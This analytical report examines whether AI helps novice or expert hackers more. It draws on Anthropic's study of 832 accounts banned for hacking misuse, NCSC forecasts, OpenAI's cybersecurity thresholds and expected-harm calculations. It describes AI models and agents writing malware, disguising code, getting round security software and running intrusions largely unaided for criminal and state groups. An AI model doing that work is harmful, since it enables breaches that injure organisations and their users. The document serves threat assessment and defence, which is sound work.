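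Fagerland's search partly avoids this problem, because he looked for exposed copies of Cairn rather than for victims. He found about two dozen in malicious use, including one whose owner had tried to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. But the hacker with 100 victims was the most prolific of these users, and so is a poor guide to the typical one. The 8% is how often that hacker's agents got into a site, so it can't be used as the success rate for people who try this.

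These cases may also not be typical of how criminals use AI. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (June 2026) finds that attackers have adopted fully autonomous hacking more slowly than expected and mostly use AI to speed up routine tasks. Several of the campaigns described here came after that report, so this may have changed.

AI companies can see some of the attackers who secure their own servers, and some of the attacks that fail. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to get access to an unreleased Claude model. He had already stolen one AI vendor's own keys to several providers' models, but he tried more than a dozen ways to reach the unreleased model and all failed.

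## Data on accounts banned for hacking

Records of banned accounts give a better idea of what ordinary attackers do with AI than case reports do, because AI companies also ban people whose attacks fail. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026.

Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators found the 832 accounts. The company banned others over the same period, but the researchers included only those with enough detail to classify. A user banned after asking Claude two suspicious questions would probably have been left out, so the 832 accounts were likely more active than the typical banned account.

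The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that groups attackers' techniques under 14 goals. They recorded 13,873 actions, covering 482 techniques and all 14 goals. That is about 17 actions per account. The median account used 16 techniques, so the researchers seem to have counted each technique once per account, however often the account used it.

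### The risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding up three parts.

| Part | Maximum points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | The person's intent and technical skill, efforts to avoid detection, and other intelligence about them |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the product they used was |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or potential consequences |

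Claude grades the person's technical skill based on their prompts and use of tools. Coding agents and direct programming access score higher than the chat product because they make it easier to automate an attack.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the score is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them so that a worrying account still stands out when one part is missing. They give the example of someone who clearly means harm and builds working malware, but has no known victim. With invented scores of 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and zero for impact, adding would give that person 60, while multiplying would give zero.

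This is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but it makes the score a poor measure of damage. An account with no impact points could score up to 70, while the average in the study was 46.8. The score doesn't measure uplift either, because it includes no estimate of what the same person could have done without Claude.

### What the accounts used AI for

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks.

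| Use of AI | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or getting round security software | 54.9% |
| Spreading from machine to machine inside a network | 6.5% |

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual report on data breaches that includes an earlier version of this data, explains that writing code for a technique counted, as did having the AI carry it out. A program for stealing files would count even if nobody ran it, so the third row doesn't show that over half of these people had already broken in somewhere.

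Only 54 accounts used AI to spread inside a network, which used to require experienced operators. The others may never have got into a network, or may have spread through it without AI. Claude may also have refused to help, or Anthropic may have banned them before they reached this stage. The data contain many more examples of AI replacing a programmer than of AI replacing an operator.

Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, about ten points above the overall average, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. This result is partly circular, because someone working inside a real network can do more harm, which earns impact points. Guru and colleagues also say that their scoring gives this kind of activity the most weight.

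Verizon reports that less than 1% of the 793 accounts in the earlier version, or seven at most, were in the "high" or "critical" tiers. So most of the 54 were almost certainly in the medium or low tier. Guru and colleagues also report that several techniques were three to five times more common among the highest-risk accounts. If they mean the top two tiers, that comparison is based on only a few accounts.

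### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. If each half contained about 416 accounts, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points, so the 23-point rise is too large to be due to chance.

Better detection might. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed. For detection to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at catching medium-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones:

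(56/44) / (33/67) ≈ 2.6.

That would be a big improvement in six months, but possible for a company that was actively looking for these people. A smaller improvement could easily explain part of the rise.

The scores may also have risen less than the percentages suggest. If many accounts score close to the line between low and medium, a small increase moves a lot of them over it. If scores follow a bell curve, an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share above the line from 33% to 56%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, which is a guess, that is about 6 points out of 100.

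Improvements in Claude could have added some of those points without any change in the attackers. Part of the score depends on how far the model can enable the harm, so a person who made the same request in both halves could score higher in the second because a newer model was better at it. The danger would still have increased, but the higher score would not be evidence of who was behind the accounts.

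Some separate evidence suggests that people's behaviour changed. Use of AI to look up which accounts exist on a network rose by 8.9%, and use of it to automate data theft rose by 6.2%. Use of it to develop tools fell by 12%, and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. These changes all point towards more activity inside networks, but they are modest. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, and the most common techniques hardly changed.

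Guru and colleagues say more low- and mid-skilled people were using AI in live operations by the second half. This would be the most useful result in the study for comparing experts with novices, but they don't give the numbers. They also say the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a selection of banned accounts can't show that.

### Skill and risk

Technical skill turned out to be a poor guide to the rest of the score. Skill earns points in the threat part, so the researchers took those points out before comparing the two. They found a correlation of r = 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for:

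0.28² ≈ 0.08.

Differences in skill therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. If both measures follow a bell curve, the more skilled of two randomly chosen accounts will score higher on the rest about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if skill made no difference. With 832 accounts, the 95% interval for the correlation is about 0.22 to 0.34, so the relationship is weak but unlikely to be due to chance.

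The true correlation is probably stronger, because Claude estimates people's skill from what they type, and short instructions to an agent are an unreliable sign of skill. Errors in those estimates weaken the measured correlation. If the skill grades and the remaining scores each had a reliability of 0.6 (another guess), the true correlation would be 0.28/0.6, or about 0.47, and skill would account for 22% of the variation.

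Skill may look less important among Anthropic's banned accounts than among attackers generally, because the best government teams are mostly missing from the data, as they are from Anthropic's case reports. Similarly, height does little to predict who scores most in professional basketball, because nearly all the players are tall. The correlation of 0.28 is therefore some evidence about amateurs and moderately skilled criminals, but very little about the distance between a novice and an intelligence agency.

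Guru and colleagues also removed the skill points from the overall score and found that the six highest accounts stayed in the same order. The full rankings with and without skill points had a correlation of 0.96, but a high correlation is expected because the two rankings share all their other points.

### Testing the collapsed gap

Anthropic claimed in September that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored teams and individuals. It based this claim on a few notable cases, and the account data allow a partial test on a larger group. The test is partial because the last of these bans came in March 2026, while the cases behind the claim run from December 2025 to August 2026, and models improved a lot between March and August.

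The number of techniques that accounts used seems to support the claim. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues add that five years ago, 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced, mature operation.

But Anthropic also argues, reasonably, that the number of techniques someone uses is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30. If that is right, similar counts are weak evidence that beginners have caught up with experts. The figures also cover only what people used AI for, so they leave out what skilled people could do without it. And nobody counted techniques in the same way five years ago, so there is no earlier figure to show whether the gap has collapsed.

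The evidence is stronger for a claim about labour and tools alone. Claude helped the users of 560 accounts write malware, which had been the most expensive stage of the famous attacks whose costs Google's experts estimated. Many of these users would otherwise have had to learn to program, or find or buy somebody else's tool.

Existing malicious programs that used the same techniques often wouldn't have been hard to find, though. Verizon checked how many known malicious programs used each technique the accounts asked for help with. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the requests involved a technique with one known program or none. People were mostly getting their own version of something that already existed. That can still help them, since antivirus software may not recognise a newly written program, but it is a smaller change than gaining an ability that only states had.

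Verizon's measure misses an important kind of rarity because ATT&CK classifies attacks by method. Breaking into a web server through a zero-day counts as the same technique as breaking in through a flaw from 2019, so an account that had found several zero-days could look ordinary.

### Whether orchestration is a skill

Guru and colleagues write that the difference between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", meaning the use of a scaffold to have AI chain the stages of an attack together and decide what to try next. Their main example is GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored operation. It got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, although dozens of medium-risk accounts used at least as many.

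The score is consistent with the technique count because none of the score's three parts gives points for using more techniques. GTG-1002 scored highly because it had a clear purpose, gave the AI most of the work and broke into real government targets.

However, the three maximums add up to 100, so a perfect score requires full marks for everything, including technical skill. The best example of orchestration is therefore also a highly skilled group, and it is impossible to tell from this case whether orchestration or skill made the group dangerous. The other accounts don't help much, because ATT&CK has no category for orchestration and the 13,873 recorded actions don't include it. The claim may well be right, but it is based on one case and the researchers' experience, while the correlation of 0.28 is based on 832 accounts.

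This claim is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap has collapsed. If orchestration is difficult, expert teams still have an advantage, and the gap has moved from writing attack tools to building and running scaffolds. Klein, one of the three researchers, had said that building GTG-1002's scaffold was the hardest part of that operation. If orchestration is easy, the gap may have collapsed, but then orchestration won't distinguish experts from amateurs for long.

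In June, Anthropic called the scaffold the "more durable differentiator" between attackers. But by September, free frameworks did much of what GTG-1002's scaffold had done, and Anthropic wrote that the group's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. The hacktivist GTG-50029 and the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies both used free frameworks.

Guru and colleagues expect people with little skill to build and operate expert-level scaffolds. On that view, attackers are divided by whether they have a scaffold, regardless of their training. But about 80% of the 832 accounts already used Claude Code, which comes with a scaffold, and the accounts that used only the chat product had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. So if orchestration separates attackers, it must involve more than having an agent.

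Orchestration software is most likely becoming free, but the user of a downloaded framework still needs judgement to choose targets and catch the agents' mistakes. Experience seemed to help with this kind of judgement in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

Anthropic could test this with the data it already has by recording whether each account's user relied on the commercial product alone, downloaded a scaffold or built one, then comparing skill and confirmed break-ins across the three groups. If unskilled people with downloaded scaffolds broke into as many well-defended targets as skilled people who built their own, orchestration would no longer give experts much of an advantage.

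### Breaches and other companies' evidence

Verizon's analysis of the accounts isn't independent of Anthropic's, because it uses largely the same data. But Verizon also has its own records of more than 22,000 breaches, which give some idea of whether the AI help made a difference to victims. These records cover October 2024 to November 2025, so they overlap with the first nine months of the account data.

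Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, but the share of breaches that started with phishing stayed at 16%. Verizon suggests that AI may help attackers write better English without making more victims fall for the message. The constant share doesn't rule out that AI made phishing more successful, because phishing breaches could have increased at the same rate as other breaches.

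Another 32% of the AI-assisted entry techniques involved exploiting software flaws. The share of breaches that started this way did rise, from 20% to 31% in a year. AI may have contributed, but organisations also got slower at fixing flaws. They fully fixed 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38%, and the median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Attackers could have benefited from these delays without AI. The breach data also predate the 2026 models, and Verizon warns that its view of AI's role might be out of date by publication.

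Google's evidence includes more about skilled groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and check attack programs. Google thinks the resulting collection of attack programs would have been impractical to manage without AI. This looks like a case of AI helping already skilled hackers do more work, much like the Russian hotel Wi-Fi campaign that Microsoft described.

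Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported the first zero-day attack program that it believes criminals developed with AI. It has "high confidence" in this, partly because the code contained a severity rating that an AI seems to have invented. The criminals planned to use the program against many targets, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. They were prominent criminal groups working together, so the case is better evidence of how AI helps organised attackers than of novices finding zero-days. The program worked only for someone who already had a valid login.

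Google's cases make orchestration look less like a sign of elite skill. A suspected Chinese state-linked group used ready-made agent frameworks against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. If software that others can also get is good enough for such a group, any advantage it has must come mostly from its people, its choice of targets, what it does with the results, or other such factors.

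Google also found attackers using automated systems to register and rotate accounts. Guru and colleagues treat each of the 832 accounts as one attacker, but a persistent attacker may have had several. The man whose sessions OALABS recovered used both Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, so neither company's records alone would contain his whole campaign. If skilled attackers spread their work over more accounts and models than beginners do, the activity on each account will reflect only part of their ability.

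## Expert assessments and arguments about who gains most

British officials forecast who would gain from AI before there were many AI-assisted attacks to study. The NCSC published its first assessment in January 2024 and its second in May 2025. Both distinguish between classes of attacker, so readers can check them against later events.

### The NCSC's forecasts

In 2024, the NCSC expected novices to gain at least as much from AI as anyone else at three of the five attack stages it rated. It expected almost no gains for anyone over the following two years in spreading through a network.

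The forecast about spreading through networks failed first for the experts. In September 2025, Claude did much of this work for GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored operation. The forecast held longer for everyone else, since only 54 of the 832 accounts in Anthropic's data used AI to spread through networks. But in early 2026, just as the forecast's two-year period ended, the low-to-medium-skilled attacker that Amazon studied was moving from firewalls into companies' internal networks.

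The NCSC also expected sophisticated uses to require expertise and good training data. It thought AI would have to be trained on high-quality exploits to write malware that evades detection, and saw a realistic possibility that top states had collected enough malware to train it. But the Russian hackers and the students in Changsha did their most advanced work with commercial models, without training anything themselves.

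The NCSC was mostly right that skilled people would make the most advanced use of AI, but private training data seems to have mattered less than it thought. That removes one reason to expect governments to stay far ahead. However, a government that had trained its own model on secret exploits probably wouldn't appear in the public cases.

The NCSC's May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely" up to 2027 and said skilled people would have to stay involved. British intelligence analysts use "unlikely" to mean a probability of about 25–35%, which leaves a substantial chance that such attacks will happen in that period.

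Whether the forecast is right now depends on what counts as "advanced". In October 2026, one hacker's agents broke into more than 100 companies' websites after very short instructions, but mostly through basic flaws. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved UK AISI's hardest cyber range with no human help, but no security team was defending it. Nobody has publicly documented a fully automated attack on a well-defended organisation, so the forecast may still turn out to be right. However, the agency seems very unlikely to make it again, since its December 2026 blog post is titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

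The analysts still expected skilled criminals to sell AI tools that would help novices with opportunistic information gathering and disruption. BabidiGhost fits this forecast well because he relied on a more skilled crew's tools. But he took over more than 1,000 servers, so the tools helped him more than the forecast suggests.

### Assessments in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review published in February, said that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. It attributed this to agents running irrelevant commands, losing track of what they had done and failing to recover from simple errors. It also said it was unclear whether AI had enabled anyone to carry out a substantial attack beyond their own level of skill. This was a fair description of the evidence at the time, but eight months later there was a good candidate for an autonomous attack, and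 several people had broken into systems they apparently couldn't have broken into alone.

British officials' warnings in 2026 were mostly about scale. In April, Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, wrote that AI would probably increase the scale and impact of attacks and make it easier for less skilled people to carry them out (IT Security Guru, 2026). In November, he warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. He blamed old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit in bulk, rather than new kinds of attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

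The officials' main evidence was that software makers were fixing far more flaws, including over 1,000 in the Linux kernel in one month. The officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The NCSC did report a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks that month, but the number of AI-driven attacks would rise even if the same attackers made the same number of attacks and switched to AI.

Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, by writers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents", which would run an operation that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and at least a million dollars. Such an operation is around the level of the famous criminal groups on RAND's scale of attackers, or a little above. The writers thought these agents could be feasible before the end of the decade.

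They expect states to want these agents because skilled operators are scarce. After Russia invaded Ukraine, its hacking became cruder within weeks as it used up its initial resources, and agents could have kept the better attacks going. They then expect the technology to spread as costs fall, until a mid-tier criminal group might have skills that only the NSA's elite hacking unit has today. On this forecast, states gain first, but criminals gain more relative to where they started. A novice with such an agent would in effect have a professional team, but would still have to decide what to steal and what to do with it.

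### How OpenAI's thresholds treat novices and experts

AI developers also have to decide whose gains to worry about. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| High | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
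| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work without people | Finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets |

The level depends largely on who gets the help in biology, but on the task and the target in cybersecurity. OpenAI's "novice" has a basic technical background, so the term is broader than in this report. A model could reach High in cybersecurity by letting one professional team attack 1,000 companies at once, even if it were useless to novices. A model that only let novices break into neglected servers might count as High, depending on how OpenAI interprets "bottlenecks".

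OpenAI's reason is probably the size of the harm it has in mind. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. One novice could cause that much harm with a known biological weapon but almost certainly not with a known software flaw, although many novices exploiting such flaws might together do a lot of damage.

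In December 2025, OpenAI was preparing for every new model as though it might reach the "High" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' score on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% to 76% in three months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) described the danger as coming from novices, since many more people might become able to carry out attacks.

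Just Security dates OpenAI's first High rating in cybersecurity to February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The two assessments were about six months apart, which left little time to deal with mass attacks on ordinary companies before preparing for attacks on the best-defended ones.

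The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only the internal activities with Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security requirements, and it began releasing the model in September.

### The case that novices gain most

The simplest argument that novices gain most is that AI supplies the skill they lack. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, argues that computers have been separating ability from skill for decades and that AI is speeding this up. In 1998, seven hackers told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but the abilities they did have came from skills they had learned. Script kiddies could attack systems without those skills by running other people's programs,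 and someone with an AI agent may only need to give it a goal.

Schneier adds that people who skip the training don't learn the professional norms that come with it. He says murderous doctors are rare partly because becoming a doctor takes years and instils a moral code. One of his readers suggested that long training mostly keeps out people with poor impulse control. In either case, AI would give dangerous abilities to people whom training used to improve or exclude. The comparison with medicine doesn't fully fit hackers, since many highly trained ones work for criminal groups.

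The best reply is that giving a novice one missing skill helps only if he has the others. A novice who can now write malware may still not know how to get it into a company or sell what he finds there. Schneier himself says AI systems "all do better in the hands of skilled attackers". UK AISI's tests don't support his view that open models are already as good as the leading ones, but they do support his view that restrictions on the leading models gain only months.

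### The case that experts gain most

One argument is that experts gain the most from AI because it multiplies the skills and resources its user already has. Experts can notice when an agent is wrong, move it to a better target and combine its results with other information. Some also have access to restricted models and know of software flaws that are not public.

Avoiding detection is a good example. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) points out that an attacker may need only one flaw to get in, but usually has to take many steps afterwards, and defenders could notice any of them. If the chance of getting caught is q at each step, and the steps are independent, an attacker completes n steps undetected with probability

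(1 − q)ⁿ.

In an example with invented numbers, an expert runs a 1% risk at each step, a novice runs a 5% risk, and a better model halves both.

| Chance of finishing undetected | 32 steps, before | 32 steps, after | 200 steps, before | 200 steps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 72% | 85% | 13% | 37% |
| Novice | 19% | 44% | Under 0.01% | 0.6% |

In the short operation, the novice gains 25 percentage points and the expert gains 13. In the long operation, the expert gains 23 points and the novice less than one. The same improvement in the model can therefore help novices more in quick thefts and experts more in long espionage campaigns.

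This argument holds only if experts keep adding something to the agent's work. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's work in 2025. If agents learn to check themselves, experts and novices who leave them alone will run the same risk at each step, and the gap in the table will disappear. Experts would then keep only the advantages that don't come from the model, such as secret flaws, inside information and a government that wants the stolen files.

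### More easy targets than attackers

Sanabria (2026) argues in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* that skill matters less than the number of people attacking, using the 2016 breach of Uber as an example. Two criminals hired a programmer to find out which leaked passwords still gave access to companies' private code. This gave them over 100,000 working logins. They sorted the companies by the popularity of their websites and started with Uber, which was at the top. By the time they were arrested, they had used only two of the logins.

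These two criminals had many ways to break in but too little time to use them, which is the "attacker scarcity" that Irregular describes. AI agents could now work through a list like theirs for anyone, and could also replace the programmer they had to hire.

A reader of Schneier's blog made the opposite argument: defences that stop one script kiddie will stop them all, so it doesn't matter how many there are. This would be right if all novices' agents did exactly the same thing. Suppose each attempt on a company has a 5% chance of success. If 100 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

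1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If the attempts all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 5%. The actual chance is somewhere in between. Novices often use the same few models, but in Dhakal and colleagues' tests the same agent solved different challenges on different runs. The reader's objection is strongest for companies with no serious weaknesses to find and weakest for those Sanabria is worried about.

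An increase in novice hackers may also give experts more to steal. Sanabria relays a warning from NorForge, the company that found the exposed agents, that capable criminals could take over these agents or steal the data the agents had collected.

### What defenders gain

Tests of attackers leave out the help AI gives defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, the NCSC's operations director, Paul Chichester, said that government teams were using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. If defenders use AI to fix the simplest weaknesses first, novices will lose most of their targets, while experts can move on to harder ones.

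But the people who fix flaws are often not the people novices attack. Large software makers can afford to search their own code with the best models. A small firm still has to install the fix, and may be running a product so old that nobody makes fixes for it. In 2025 the NCSC saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027, and expected a divide between organisations that keep up and a large proportion that don't. The agency also thinks attackers will probably be using AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

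Better defence could hurt experts more than novices for a while. When a software maker fixes a zero-day, the flaw becomes known. A spy agency that had kept it secret can no longer use it against well-run organisations, but novices can now ask an AI agent to exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Whether defenders' use of AI widens or narrows the gap therefore depends at least as much on how quickly the slowest organisations install fixes as on how many flaws AI finds.

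### Comparing the expected harm

These arguments are partly about different quantities, and it helps to write out the harm a group of attackers can expect to cause in a year:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × success rate × damage per success.

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Group | Attackers | Attempts each | Success rate | Damage per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
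| Novices without AI | 1,000 | 20 | 1% | $5,000 | $1 million |
| Novices with AI | 10,000 | 100 | 5% | $5,000 | $250 million |
| Expert teams without AI | 20 | 10 | 15% | $1 million | $30 million |
| Expert teams with AI | 20 | 30 | 20% | $1 million | $120 million |

Here each novice break-in does 1/200 as much damage as an expert one, but novices with AI still do about twice as much harm in total as the expert teams. AI adds $249 million to the novices' harm and $90 million to the experts'. Much of the difference comes from the number of attackers. Training an expert takes years, so the number of expert teams stays at 20, while AI can turn someone into an attacker in an afternoon.

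Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. If organisations install fixes faster and the novices' success rate falls from 5% to 1%, their harm falls to $50 million. The novices could also run out of victims. If only 20,000 firms are vulnerable and robbing the same firm twice adds nothing, the harm can't exceed $100 million, even with 50,000 successful attacks.

Novices' greater numbers help them least against hardened targets. Suppose a successful attack on such a target does $1 million of harm, whoever carries it out, but novices succeed only once in 100,000 attempts. A million attempts by novices would then produce ten successes and $10 million of harm. If their AI agents can't get in at all, there is no harm, however many novices try.

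An average can also hide a rare disaster. If one of the expert teams' 120 successes does $1 billion of damage instead of $1 million, their total rises from $120 million to about $1.1 billion. Matching that would take more than four times as many novices. OpenAI's focus on severe harm makes most sense if one believes such disasters cause most of the total damage.

Some damage is hard to measure in dollars. In 2015, Chinese intelligence copied the security clearance files of millions of American government employees and contractors, which Just Security cites as an example of an operation with strategic effects. Thousands of thefts from online shops wouldn't have the same effects.

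RUSI reports that the NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting British critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about 75% had links to states. That figure counts incidents rather than damage, and the NCSC will see fewer amateurs because it handles the more serious cases. The data also mostly predates the strongest models of 2026, so it is little help in predicting how many attackers will be novices next year.
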